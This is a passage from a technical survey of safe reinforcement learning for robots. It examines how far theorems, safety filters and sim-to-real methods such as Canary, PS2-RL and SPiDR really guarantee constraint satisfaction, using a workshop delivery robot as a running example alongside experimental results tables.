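Tangri and Calliess extend CPO's theorem to the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a budget. Their algorithm, Canary, relies on *Cantelli's inequality*, which holds for any distribution with a finite mean and standard deviation σ:

Pr(cost is at least λ above its mean) ≤ σ² / (σ² + λ²)

If the workshop robot averages 5 unsafe steps per delivery and its budget is 25, then λ = 20. The inequality guarantees that at most 2% of deliveries exceed the budget only if σ is no more than about 2.9. Many policies with a larger σ would also meet the 2% target, but the inequality can't be used to show this, so Canary tends to be overcautious.

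Canary's worst-case bound on each update contains the same factor of 1/(1 − γ)² as CPO's. The experiments don't discount costs, so γ = 1 and the bound is infinite. Canary still did well on its three simulated tasks. The table lists the share of episodes that went over budget (the target was 2%) and then the reward, both averaged over the second half of training and across 30 random seeds. CVaR-CPO limits the average cost of the worst episodes, while the version of CPO used here records only whether each episode went over budget.

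| Task | Canary | CVaR-CPO | CPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with an energy budget | 0.2% / 81 | 3.8% / 123 | 3.0% / 203 | 69% / 1,321 |
| Point robot among hazards | 1.1% / 4.0 | 1.5% / 6.4 | 6.0% / 12.1 | 51% / 69 |
| Grid world with icy squares | 1.6% / 0.67 | 2.0% / 0.93 | 4.1% / 0.96 | 31% / 1.0 |

Canary met the 2% target in every run on the first task and in 87% of runs on the other two, but it earned less reward than CVaR-CPO throughout. The Point robot's budget was also generous, since an episode with a total cost of 100 still counted as safe.

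On the first two tasks, every trained policy exceeded Canary's own constraint, and the algorithm never achieved the condition that the theorem is about. Most policies still met the 2% target because Cantelli's inequality is so cautious. If Tangri and Calliess had made the less cautious assumption that costs follow a bell curve, they would have underestimated the violation probability on the first task by a factor of about two million.

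### Safe in the end

Other theorems cover only the policy that training converges to. Achiam and colleagues note that Lagrangian methods guarantee constraint satisfaction for this final policy but not for the policies before it. One such method, RCPO, adjusts the penalty much more slowly than the policy. According to Wagner and colleagues, it converges to a locally optimal policy that satisfies the constraints, but this result assumes, among other things, that every local optimum satisfies them. That assumption rules out a common failure, in which the workshop robot might settle on a route past people because every small change makes it worse, even though a completely different route would be safe.

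SB-TRPO's convergence theorem for finite problems doesn't need this assumption and holds for any starting policy. The cost never rises, and Wagner and colleagues show that it can't stall while a safer policy exists. If it stalled at some policy, a mixture of that policy and a safer one would lie inside the trust region and have a lower cost, so the next update would lower the cost. This argument requires the learner to mix policies freely, which a neural network of fixed size generally can't do.

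The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, so the cost might become acceptable after the 20 million steps the experiments used, or only after 20 trillion. The weaker result for the practical algorithm doesn't specify how small an update must be to lower the cost. The program tests candidate updates using estimated costs, which may be wrong.

### From the proof to the program

The proofs typically assume exact gradients, finitely many states or very small steps, but the experiments use sampled gradients, continuous states and steps large enough to finish training in a reasonable time. CPO's implementation, for instance, replaces the cost with a linear approximation and then solves the resulting problem only approximately. Both changes are sensible, but with them the program doesn't carry out the update in the theorem.

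The best defence of these theorems is that they help researchers design algorithms, even when the constants are too loose to guarantee anything. Wagner and colleagues developed SB-TRPO after working out why CPO gets stuck with a cost limit of zero, and their experiments showed the improvement they expected. Theory can also yield testable predictions. Tangri and Calliess calculated how noisy different training signals become as the permitted violation probability falls. If 1% of episodes go over budget, a method that only counts such episodes learns about violations from about ten episodes in every thousand. Canary uses the costs of all episodes, so they predicted that its signal would stay steady when unsafe episodes are rare, as long as most episodes have some cost, and measurements on the grid world matched this prediction.

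This is a good reason to prove such theorems and to prefer algorithms derived from them. But at the settings these experiments used, none of the theorems gives an engineer a useful violation rate for a particular trained robot, so evidence of safety has to come from safeguards around the policy or tests of the policy itself.

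## What does a safety filter guarantee, and what does it cost the task?

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors. It checks each action the policy outputs and corrects or replaces any that fail the check. The check is the same for a good policy and a bad one, so the guarantee depends on how the filter distinguishes safe actions from unsafe ones, not on how well the policy was trained. Some filters use a model that engineers supply, and others use a critic that learns from experience.

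### How a verified state stays verified

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) reserves the term "provably safe" for methods that enforce hard limits during both training and operation. It describes all such methods in terms of a *safety function*, which takes a state and a proposed action and returns 1 if it can verify the action and 0 otherwise. An action passes if every state it could lead to is within the safety limits and offers at least one verified action. The function must never approve an unsafe action, though it may reject some safe ones.

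The guarantee follows by induction. Suppose the robot starts in a state with a verified action and takes it. The next state is then safe and has a verified action of its own, so the robot can repeat the step until the episode ends. If the function checked only that the next state was safe, it could approve a move that leaves the robot going too fast to stop in time on the following step.

### A stopping-distance filter

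For the workshop robot, a simple filter could approve an action only if the robot would still be able to brake to a standstill before the nearest obstacle. Suppose the brakes take effect 0.1 seconds after the command and then slow the robot by b metres per second squared. From speed v, the robot needs

stopping distance = 0.1v + v²/(2b)

At 1.5 m/s with b = 5 m/s², this is 0.15 + 0.225 = 0.375 metres.

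Suppose the robot is driving at this speed towards a pallet 0.6 metres away. After one more step of 0.1 seconds, the pallet will be 0.45 metres away and the robot will still be able to stop in time, so the filter allows the step. Another step would leave only 0.3 metres, which is too little room to stop. The filter therefore brakes the robot, which stops 7.5 centimetres short of the pallet.

This proof assumes that the robot brakes at 5 m/s². If the floor allows only 3 m/s², the robot needs 0.15 + 0.375 = 0.525 metres to stop from 1.5 m/s. The filter still approves that speed with 0.375 metres of clear floor, so the robot hits the pallet at about 0.95 m/s. The induction is still valid, but its braking assumption is false.

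Krasowski and colleagues call a model *conformant* if it covers all the safety-relevant behaviour of the real system. The model can be much simpler than the robot as long as it overestimates the uncertainty. Engineers can check a model against recorded behaviour, but that check doesn't cover floors the robot hasn't driven on. The guarantee also requires the measured state to be accurate to within known error bounds, so it doesn't cover a pallet that the sensors miss.

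The obvious precaution is to assume weaker brakes, but this makes the robot slower. Suppose it drives down a 30-metre aisle where it can count on only 0.375 metres of clear floor ahead:

| Braking assumed by the filter | Highest permitted speed | Time for the aisle | Stopping distance if the floor allows 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 1.50 m/s | 20 s | 0.525 m (crash) |
| 3 m/s² | 1.23 m/s | 24 s | 0.375 m |
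| 2 m/s² | 1.04 m/s | 29 s | 0.28 m |
| 1 m/s² | 0.77 m/s | 39 s | 0.18 m |

A designer who assumes 1 m/s² when the floor always allows at least 3 m/s² makes the trip about 60% longer than necessary. But without knowing the worst floor, the designer can't tell how much of this margin is unnecessary.

Moving people make the problem harder. With good brakes, the robot takes 0.4 seconds to stop from 1.5 m/s. Someone walking towards it at the same speed covers 0.6 metres in that time, so the filter needs 0.975 metres of clear floor instead of 0.375. No filter can stop a person from walking into a parked robot. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers often weaken the safety requirement to exclude unavoidable violations that others cause. This is reasonable, but it means a robot can meet its guarantee and still be involved in an accident.

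Some theorems allow for an imperfect model by limiting how bad a violation can be. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) proves that bounded disturbances cause only bounded violations with ATACOM, the safety layer described earlier. The team also used ATACOM to continue training a real air-hockey robot.

### Replacement, projection and masking

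Suppose the policy proposes 1.5 m/s, but the filter can verify safety only up to 1.23 m/s. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways to handle this.

*Action replacement* replaces the proposal with a verified action, which can be a random speed between 0 and 1.23 m/s or a failsafe action such as braking. *Action projection* chooses the verified action closest to the proposal, here 1.23 m/s. *Action masking* removes the unverified actions before the policy chooses. If the robot has a fixed list of speeds, masking sets the probability of every speed above 1.23 m/s to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1.

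Projection requires solving an optimisation problem at every step. One common approach uses a *control barrier function* h, which is positive inside the safe region, and requires h to shrink no faster than a chosen multiple of its value. For example, if h is the distance to a wall and the multiple is 2 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1 m/s from half a metre away, but only 0.2 m/s from 10 centimetres. This h works only if the robot can change its speed almost instantly. Finding a valid h is much harder for a robot with weak brakes or for moving obstacles.

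Krasowski and colleagues compared the three approaches on two simulated tasks: balancing an inverted pendulum and holding a drone at a fixed point in a vertical plane. They combined each approach with five model-free learners (TD3, soft actor-critic (SAC), deep Q-network (DQN) and two versions of PPO) and ran each combination with ten random seeds. All the filters used the same set of verified states. The filtered learners never violated the limits during training, while the unfiltered ones still violated them after their performance had levelled off. The disturbances stayed within the bounded range that the filters assumed, so the experiment confirms the proof but doesn't test what happens when the model is wrong.

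Replacement earned the most reward on average and relied on the filter least. Projection often put the system at the edge of the verified set, where few verified actions remained for the next step, and small numerical errors sometimes left the optimisation without a solution. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless a team already has a suitable formulation. Masking was easy with a fixed list of actions, but their version for continuous actions works only when the verified actions form a box with the same centre as the full range.

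Replacement and projection both worked best when the learner lost a constant amount of reward each time the filter changed its action. With this penalty, the filtered learners earned more reward than the average unfiltered one. Without it, a policy has less reason to stop proposing unsafe actions, because the filter corrects them anyway.

The filters reduced these learners' reward little or not at all, but the tasks were favourable because a pendulum or drone earns the most reward by staying near its target, which is also a safe place to be. A delivery robot, by contrast, earns more by driving fast past people. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an overcautious safety function can leave a vehicle with only trivial options, such as standing at the side of the road forever.

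### Filters that learn what is dangerous

If no model is available, the robot can learn a *safety critic*, a function that estimates future cost or the chance of failure after each action, and use it as the filter. The robot then starts without a reliable filter because it lacks prior knowledge, and the guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy.

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train the critic only on whether the robot has failed. To make it cautious, they raise its risk estimates for actions that the current policy would choose and lower them for actions in the recorded data. The critic therefore tends to overestimate the risk of unfamiliar actions. Before each step, the robot draws an action from the policy and takes it if the estimated risk is below a threshold. Otherwise it draws again, up to about 100 times, and takes the action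 with the lowest estimated risk if none passes.

The theorem states that after each policy update, with high probability,

Pr(failure) ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here χ is the permitted failure probability and ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate. The last term also appears in CPO's bound. Δ is new, and is the average amount by which the critic overestimates how much an action raises the risk. A larger overestimate lowers the bound, but if the critic underestimates this increase on average, Δ is negative and the bound rises.

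With the values used earlier for CPO (δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1), the last term is about 1,400. Cancelling it would require a Δ of about 14, which is impossible because the quantities involved are probabilities. The bound can be useful only if ε or δ is much smaller.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, including a robot arm that pushes an upright block without toppling it and a four-legged robot that must not fall. The method reduced catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better task performance. Even with the permitted failure probability set to zero, the robots still failed quite a few times, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training. The failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. Stricter limits reduced failures but slowed learning. Bharadhwaj and colleagues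 acknowledge that a robot that learns entirely online can't avoid all failures, because the critic learns about danger only from them.

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) controls the average cost by giving the robot a *risk budget*, the expected future cost it may still incur. A backup critic estimates the lowest future cost achievable after each action. If the policy's proposal would exceed the remaining budget, the method mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost.

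For example, suppose the workshop robot has a budget of 3 unsafe steps. Its proposed route through the aisle needs at least 5, while braking needs 1. Ignoring discounting, ProSh makes the robot brake with probability λ, where

5(1 − λ) + 1λ = 3, so λ = 1/2

The robot therefore still drives into the aisle half the time. It continues with a budget of 5 if it drives in and 1 if it brakes. As with the mixed routes earlier, the limit holds only on average.

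If the starting budget is at least the estimated minimum cost, the theorem guarantees that

expected discounted cost ≤ starting budget + 2Δ/(1 − γ)

Here Δ is the backup critic's largest error over all states and actions, including states the robot has never visited, such as those in the resin corridor. With γ = 0.99, a Δ of 0.1 adds 20 to the bound. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that the error shrinks to zero in finite problems with sufficient exploration, but that requires trying every action in every state many times, including the dangerous ones.

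The ProSh experiments covered six Safety-Gymnasium tasks with three random seeds. On the two Velocity tasks, ProSh's average cost stayed under the limit of 10 throughout training, and on the two Circle tasks it did so after a few steps. On the simulated cheetah, ProSh earned more reward than CPO and FOCOPS and was safer. On the Goal tasks, where the limit was 5, it had a lower average cost than CPO and FOCOPS but also earned less reward. PPO-Saute, an algorithm that shows the policy how much of its cost budget remains, was the safest on the Goal tasks but earned very little reward. These are average costs, so they don't show how many episodes had no violations.

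Adaptive chance-constrained safeguards (ACS), which Chen and colleagues used on the fruit-picking Kuka arm, adjust how cautious the filter is to the robot's present risk. One critic estimates the risk V in the current state and another estimates A, the change in risk that an action would cause. In its simplest form, the filter requires

A ≤ α − V

where α is the tolerated risk. If α is 0.2 and the present risk is 0.05, an action may add up to 0.15. If the present risk is already 0.3, the action has to lower it by at least 0.1. When an action fails the test, the filter changes it in small steps in the direction that reduces the estimated risk fastest.

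The core of the proof is adding V to both sides, which shows that the expected risk after the action is at most α. But the bound holds for the true values of V and A, and the theorem does not account for errors in the robot's learned estimates. The experiments also used α = 0.2, so even with perfect critics the filter would allow a substantial discounted risk of failure.

Besides testing the Kuka arm, Chen and colleagues had a physical humanoid with 53 controllable joints reach for fruit while keeping a natural posture. Over 50 episodes, ACS succeeded 50% of the time and averaged 0.28 collisions, compared with 64% and 1.0 for PPO. In simulation, the ranking depended on the task. When a four-legged robot had to run within a speed limit, conservative safety critics had the lowest cost rate, at 0.002, compared with 0.016 for ACS and 0.48 for PPO. They also had the lowest return, at 1,025, compared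 with 1,104 for ACS and 1,513 for PPO.

A filter can also combine a learned critic with written rules. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) use rules to score the safety of each step that a simulated vehicle takes on a street grid. A critic then learns the probability that a whole manoeuvre, such as driving to the next junction, will finish safely. The filter multiplies the policy's probability of choosing each manoeuvre by this safety probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the policy is equally likely to choose either of two manoeuvres, with 90% and 10% chances of finishing safely, the vehicle will still take the dangerous one 10% of the time.

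On the larger of Ascari and colleagues' two maps, learning the critic during training reduced total violations by 87% compared with the same learner without a filter, and by 83% compared with a Lagrangian version. Training the critic beforehand brought violations close to zero. Both results assume favourable conditions, with correct rules and noise-free sensors.

### A learned backup inside a proven filter

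Filters that use a model give stronger guarantees but have been hard to build for complex robots. Krasowski and colleagues describe Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, a standard way to calculate the set of verified states, as infeasible beyond about four state variables. Designers can use a smaller set that is easier to calculate, but then the filter also blocks many safe actions.

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, avoid calculating the whole set. Their method, PS2-RL, starts from a small region that engineers can verify by hand, such as a drone's states close to hovering, where a simple controller can keep it indefinitely. The method then has two phases:

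1. A *backup policy* learns to reach this region quickly without breaking the limits. It earns βᴺ for arriving safely after N steps, with β slightly below 1, and nothing if it fails.
2. The task policy learns with a projection layer attached. At every step, the layer uses the equations of motion to simulate the backup policy from the present state. It permits only actions that keep a safe return available, and it chooses the permitted action closest to the task policy's proposal.

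The layer resembles the stopping-distance filter, with a learned recovery manoeuvre in place of braking. Nobody has to prove that the backup policy works everywhere, because the layer runs a new simulation of it from each state. A poor backup policy makes the permitted region smaller but not unsafe. If the robot starts in a state from which the backup policy can return safely, the theorem guarantees that it stays within its limits at every control step, whatever the task policy proposes. Under further conditions, including fast enough control, the guarantee also holds between steps.

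Yun and colleagues tested the method in simulation on two tasks where the ideal path breaks the limits. A vehicle had to follow a winding path that left its lane, and a drone with ten state variables had to fly a vertical loop that rose half a metre above the permitted ceiling. They trained each method with ten random seeds and ran 1,000 test episodes per seed. The table shows each error, averaged over the middle half of the ten training runs, followed by the share of all 10,000 episodes without a violation.

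| Method | Vehicle: sideways error / safe episodes | Drone: position error / safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, low penalty | 0.53 m / 1.8% | 1.00 m / 47.3% |
| SAC, high penalty | 1.11 m / 100% | 1.14 m / 99.9% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.52 m / 30.0% | 1.94 m / 58.6% |
| CPO | 2.51 m / 64.2% | 10.62 m / 70.0% |
| CBF-RL (control barrier filter) | 1.75 m / 100% | 3.71 m / 100% |
| MPS (switches to a recovery policy) | 0.68 m / 97.8% | 1.99 m / 100% |
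| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 0.97 m / 100% | 1.34 m / 100% |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 0.53 m / 100% | 0.59 m / 100% |

The two PS2-RL rows show how much an overcautious filter can worsen task performance. Both versions were always safe, but the drone had less than half the position error with a learned backup policy than with a hand-designed one. The learned policy could return safely from 84% of the sampled task-relevant states, compared with 60% for the hand-designed one. Near the ceiling, the figures were 69% and 36%, so the drone could fly closer to the limit before the filter intervened.

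SAC with a high penalty also completed all 10,000 vehicle episodes without a violation, although it has no safety filter and no proof of safety. The two methods therefore can't be distinguished by PS2-RL's and SAC's violation counts on that task. On the drone task, SAC with a high penalty had a few violations.

The filter was fast enough for real-time control in these tests, taking 0.62 milliseconds per decision on a graphics processor, while the drone needed a new command every 20 milliseconds. When Yun and colleagues constrained the drone with two walls as well as a ceiling, the policies remained safe in every episode and each decision took 0.82 milliseconds. The proof requires known, deterministic dynamics, and Yun and colleagues haven't tested the filter on hardware or with uncertain dynamics.

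### Whose guarantee is it?

PS2-RL trains its task policy with SAC, a model-free algorithm, but its safety guarantee comes entirely from a filter that uses equations of motion. The system as a whole is therefore not model-free.

Yun and colleagues took the PS2-RL drone policy that tracked the loop best and switched off its projection layer. The share of safe episodes fell from 100% to zero, and the drone rose an average of about half a metre above the ceiling. The policy hadn't learned to stay below the ceiling because the layer had always corrected it. They then attached the layer to a policy trained without safety measures, and all 1,000 episodes were safe.

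Learning improved performance. The policy trained with the layer had tracking errors 41% to 45% smaller than the policy given the layer only for the test. The learned backup policy also helped by enlarging the region in which the layer allows the drone to fly.

ProSh, ACS and conservative safety critics are entirely model-free, so their safety comes from learning. But their bounds depend on the accuracy of a critic, which is least reliable where the robot has the least experience.

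A model-based filter's proof still applies after a team retrains the workshop robot's policy, provided the filter is unchanged. If someone polishes the floor, the team has to check the filter's braking figure again, even though the policy is the same. Bypassing the filter to save a few seconds per delivery may make the robot less safe than one that never had a filter, because its policy may have learned to rely on being corrected.

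## Does safety learned in simulation hold on a real robot?

A filter with the wrong braking figure can let the workshop robot hit a pallet. A policy trained in simulation depends on many more simulator settings, including friction, motor strength, sensor noise, the delay between command and movement, and how the simulated people walk. An error in any of them can raise the safety cost on the real robot, and training usually leaves no room for an increase.

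### No margin left

Suppose the robot learns in simulation to pass people at 51 centimetres, because a wider path takes longer and only distances below 50 centimetres count as violations. On the real robot, commands take effect 0.1 seconds later than in the simulator. At 1 m/s, the robot travels another 10 centimetres towards the person before it turns, so it passes at 41 centimetres. It therefore commits a violation at every encounter, although it had none in simulation.

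A cost limit above zero doesn't provide a margin either, because the best policy for the simulator uses up the whole limit if getting closer to people saves time. In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, Han and Feng (2026) trained five methods on a Safety Gym navigation task with a cost limit of 10. The methods' average costs at the end of training were between 9.46 and 9.95.

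Outside robotics, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained eight safe-learning algorithms, including CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, to recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated diabetes patients. Each policy was trained on a single patient and tested on others whose bodies responded differently. The safety targets were to keep blood glucose in the healthy range more than 80% of the time and a clinical risk index below 5. Seven of the algorithms met both targets on the training patients but missed both on the new ones, with time in range falling by 8 to 13 percentage points. The eighth did badly on all patients. On the new patients, the seven were within four points of each other, so the change of patient mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

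This was a harsh test, because training a policy on only one patient doesn't reward it for handling others. Robotics teams usually train their policies with more variety.

### Training in many simulators

*Domain randomisation*, a common method, trains one policy in many simulators with randomly drawn properties such as friction, mass and motor strength. Because the policy can't rely on any single value for these properties, it tends to cope better with the real robot's values. The usual safety requirement is that the expected cost, averaged over the simulators, stays within the limit d.

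But a policy can meet this average and still be unsafe on a particular floor. If the workshop robot averages 5 unsafe steps per delivery on simulated floors with good grip and 45 on slippery ones, and the two kinds are equally common, its overall average is exactly 25. If the real floor is slippery, the robot would average 45.

Simulators can also share an error. *SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) proves that randomisation can then fail even if every simulator is very close to reality. In an example adapted from that paper, a workshop robot is allowed a violation on at most 3% of trips. Every simulator gives a violation rate of 3% for the fast route and 2% for the slow one, but the true rates are 4% and 3%. Training selects the fast route because it earns more reward and just meets the limit in simulation. In the real workshop, only the slow route meets the limit. Drawing more simulators of this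 kind doesn't help, because they all underestimate the risk by one percentage point.

Training on a wider range of parameter values may not help either. For a simulated race car, As and colleagues widened the training range of a throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. The car still exceeded its cost limit when they tested it in a more realistic simulator that included tyre forces.

### Adding disagreement to the cost

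As and colleagues keep domain randomisation but make the policy pay for entering situations in which the simulators disagree. Their method, SPiDR (sim-to-real via pessimistic domain randomisation), starts from a bound on the real cost:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (γL / (1 − γ)) × average model error

Both costs are expected discounted totals. The model error is the distance between the next state in the simulator and in reality, and L is the most that future cost can change per unit change in state.

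Suppose γ = 0.99, L is 1 per metre and the simulator misplaces the workshop robot by an average of 1 centimetre per step. The last term is then 99 × 0.01, or about 1. The usual benchmark limit is about 2.5 after discounting, so the simulated cost must be below about 1.5 to guarantee that the real robot meets it. With an error of 3 centimetres, the last term alone exceeds the limit, so no policy is guaranteed to meet it.

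Nobody can calculate the model error without data from the real robot, so SPiDR estimates it from simulation. Each training step works as follows:

1. The policy acts in one randomly drawn simulator.
2. The computer also calculates the next state in n other simulators, starting from the same state and action.
3. It takes the variance of these predictions for each component of the state, such as position or speed, and adds the variances up. The total is v.
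4. It records the cost as c + λv instead of c, where λ is a penalty weight that the designer chooses.

Any CMDP algorithm can then train on the recorded costs. Suppose the workshop robot brakes hard from 1.5 m/s for 0.1 seconds. It slows to 1.0 m/s on the half of the simulated floors that allow 5 m/s² of braking and to 1.2 m/s on the half that allow 3 m/s², so the variance of its speed is 0.01. If it brakes gently, at 1 m/s², it slows to 1.4 m/s on every floor and the variance is zero. With λ = 100, a step of hard braking has the same cost as a step too close to someone, while gentle braking has no cost, so the robot learns to slow down early.

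On three simulated tasks, eight or more simulators per step kept the cost within the limit, and training with up to 32 simulators took only slightly longer than ordinary domain randomisation.

### What the SPiDR theorem assumes

The main theorem is that a policy trained this way has an expected discounted cost of at most d on the real robot. If the penalty is at least as large as the last term of the bound, the penalised cost in simulation is never lower than the real cost, so keeping the penalised cost within d also keeps the real cost within d. The guarantee applies from the first real run and has no failure probability, but it limits only the average cost.

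The difficult assumption is that the penalty is large enough. The theorem uses the largest error of any simulator in the randomised set, whereas the algorithm uses λv. A second theorem bounds the largest error, with high probability, by a multiple of v plus some correction terms. One of these terms depends on how far reality is from the randomised simulators, and adding more simulators doesn't reduce it.

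This second result needs its own assumptions about the set of simulators. The real dynamics must be within a fixed KL divergence of the mixture of all the simulators. That divergence is infinite if the real robot can do something that happens in none of them, such as sliding on a resin floor when every simulated floor has good grip. The simulators' predictions for hard braking on that floor would also be nearly the same, so v would be close to zero where the penalty needs to be large. The proof rules this out by assuming that the predictions always differ by some minimum amount. It also assumes a finite number of states.

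Both theorems therefore depend on the designer choosing a good range of simulators. The first also assumes that future cost changes gradually with the state, which generally isn't true of a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold.

### A race car and a four-legged robot

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. They trained every policy only in simulation, then ran each car policy five times and each Go1 policy ten times on the real robots.

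The car had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles or leaving the arena. The cost of a collision was the car's kinetic energy, so a faster crash had a higher cost. The Go1 had to follow commands to walk and turn. It incurred a cost of 1 at every time step when any joint was in the outer quarter of its range. This limit is a precaution, since extreme joint angles can make the legs collide.

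Ordinary domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both robots, while SPiDR met it on both. The result on the Go1 was the same when PPO replaced the original learning algorithm, SAC. On the car, SPiDR also earned more reward than domain randomisation, whose faster policies often overshot the goal. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward when moved to hardware. Another method, RAMU, which trains for robustness in a single simulator, followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed all its trials without a fall. As and colleagues think RAMU failed mainly because it had no domain randomisation, which suggests that randomisation helps even though it didn't keep the cost within the limit.

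These results are good evidence that the penalty works, but they don't test transfer from simulation alone. To choose λ, As and colleagues recommend starting with a large value on the real robot and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the limit. The first run is safe only if the starting value is large enough, and choosing that value takes some knowledge of how realistic the simulator is. Later runs use real measurements to select a policy that meets the limit, so it's less surprising that the selected policy meets it.

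A simpler remedy is to train with a lower cost limit. As and colleagues tried this on the car, with limits of 7.5 and then zero. Both reduced the real cost, but not enough. With a limit of zero, the algorithm didn't find a policy that met the limit in simulation, a problem that CPO and Lagrangian methods also have. A lower limit also makes the robot equally cautious everywhere, including where the simulator is accurate.

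### A less favourable test

Han and Feng compared SPiDR with their own method on the Safety Gym task, then ran the trained policies in 64 simulated environments outside the training range. The cost limit was 10 throughout.

| Method | Cost in training | Cost after transfer | Reward after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomisation | 9.70 | 29.62 | 91 |
| Domain randomisation | 9.63 | 35.92 | 83 |
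| Training with disturbed observations | 9.76 | 24.07 | 13 |
| SPiDR | 9.95 | 11.20 | 43 |
| Han and Feng's method | 9.46 | 8.86 | 50 |

Domain randomisation was no safer than training in a single simulator. SPiDR prevented most of the increase in cost but still ended slightly above the limit. It also earned about half the reward of domain randomisation. In some runs, the SPiDR robot stopped moving to avoid further cost.

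SPiDR had stayed within the limit when As and colleagues tested it on a version of the same task. The two teams used different learning algorithms and made different changes between training and testing, and Han and Feng had less reason to tune SPiDR's penalty carefully because it was a competing method. Even so, SPiDR's safety seems to depend on choosing λ well for each task.

Han and Feng's method adapts after deployment. A network uses the robot's recent experience to estimate what kind of environment the robot is in, and the policy takes this estimate as an input. At first the estimate is poor, so the policy chooses actions by their worst likely costs. The policy becomes less cautious as data accumulates. The theorem limits the expected cost only if the real environment falls within the range of the training simulators, and this test deliberately used an environment outside that range.

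### A humanoid with the wrong weight

Mestres and colleagues also ran their RSGF-RL policies on a real humanoid and drone, but few studies measure the same violations in simulation and on hardware. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) did so for a walking policy on a Unitree H1 humanoid in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*. They trained the policy with a safe-learning method that randomly ends episodes when the robot breaks a limit, so violations reduce its expected future reward.

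The policy exceeded its limits 3.14 times a second in simulation, always by commanding too much torque, and 10.04 times a second on the real robot. The mass given in the robot's official description was off by more than 8 kilograms, over 10% of the robot's weight, and the team had only partly corrected the error before training.

They then added a filter that uses the robot's equations of motion and continually estimates forces that the equations don't account for. It reduced violations to zero in simulation and to 0.80 a second on the robot, where all of them were joints exceeding their speed limits. This fits their theorem, which allows for errors in the model. If the error in a joint's predicted acceleration is at most δ, a joint that starts within its speed limit exceeds it by at most δ/k, where k determines how quickly the filter lets the joint approach the limit. If the error is at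 most 5 rad/s² and k is 50 per second, the excess is at most 0.1 rad/s. The theorem also requires that some action satisfies all the limits at once, and on uneven ground in simulation there wasn't always one.

In a simulated test at high speed, the filter kept the robot within every limit, but none of those limits covered falling, and the robot still fell. Muraccioli and colleagues ended each run when the robot fell or broke a limit. Every run without the filter ended with a broken limit, while every run with it ended in a fall, after a median of about three seconds.

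### Learning on the real robot

Training on hardware avoids the sim-to-real gap, but safety violations during training then happen on a real robot. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, trained a Franka Research 3 arm to pick up a USB connector and insert it into a slot on a motherboard. They counted too much contact force or entry into a forbidden area of the board as an unsafe event.

Shithil and Liu's filter is a safety critic that estimates both the risk of an action and how much evidence supports that estimate. If the risk is high or the evidence is weak, a recovery policy takes over, trained beforehand on 200 demonstrations in which people steered the arm away from trouble. They trained each method in three separate three-hour sessions and tested the final policy from each session 50 times.

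| Method | Success of final policy | Unsafe events per training session |
|---|---|---|
| No safety filter (SERL) | 71% | 56 |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 70% | 37 |
| Recovery when estimated risk is high, ordinary critic | 68% | 35 |
| SEVI without the evidence check | 66% | 32 |
| SEVI | 83% | 15 |

SEVI was both the safest and the most successful method, so there was no trade-off between safety and task performance here. Most of the improvement came from the evidence check, since without it SEVI did about as well as the other recovery method. But 15 unsafe events still means one every 12 minutes, and the table doesn't give the number of violations in the final tests. The critic was also less reliable in unfamiliar conditions. It detected 57% of unsafe attempts, down from 82%, when Shithil and Liu added distracting objects and moved the cables. They state that the method doesn't guarantee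 zero violations.

Vignola and colleagues tested their model-based method on a real race car, which also learned on hardware and received 60 commands a second. The method limited cost, defined as the energy lost in collisions, and enforced the limit separately for every neural network in its group. The car stayed within the limit and earned more reward than its starting policy. A version that enforced the limit only on the average of the networks' estimates had higher costs during training. Averaging causes the same problem in domain randomisation, where low costs in some simulators can offset high costs in others.

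The strength of the claims varies as much as the measurements:

| Study | Robot and amount of testing | Task performance | Safety | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As and colleagues | Race car, 5 runs per policy; Go1, 10 runs per policy | More reward than domain randomisation on the car; no falls on the Go1 | Average cost within the limit | Guarantee on expected cost, if the penalty covers the model error |
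| Muraccioli and colleagues | H1 humanoid, about one minute per controller | Not scored on hardware | 10.04 violations a second, or 0.80 with the filter | Guarantee for the filter, if the model error is bounded and the limits are compatible |
| Shithil and Liu | Franka arm, 9 hours of training and 150 test runs | 83% success | 15 unsafe events per training session | Fewer violations, with no formal guarantee |
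| Vignola and colleagues | Race car, 3 repetitions | More reward than the starting policy | Average cost within the limit | High-probability guarantee, but for a different kind of model |

None of these safety figures is the share of runs without a violation, so a workshop manager can't use them to estimate how often a delivery would go wrong. The only success rate is for the method without a guarantee.

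### What the margin costs

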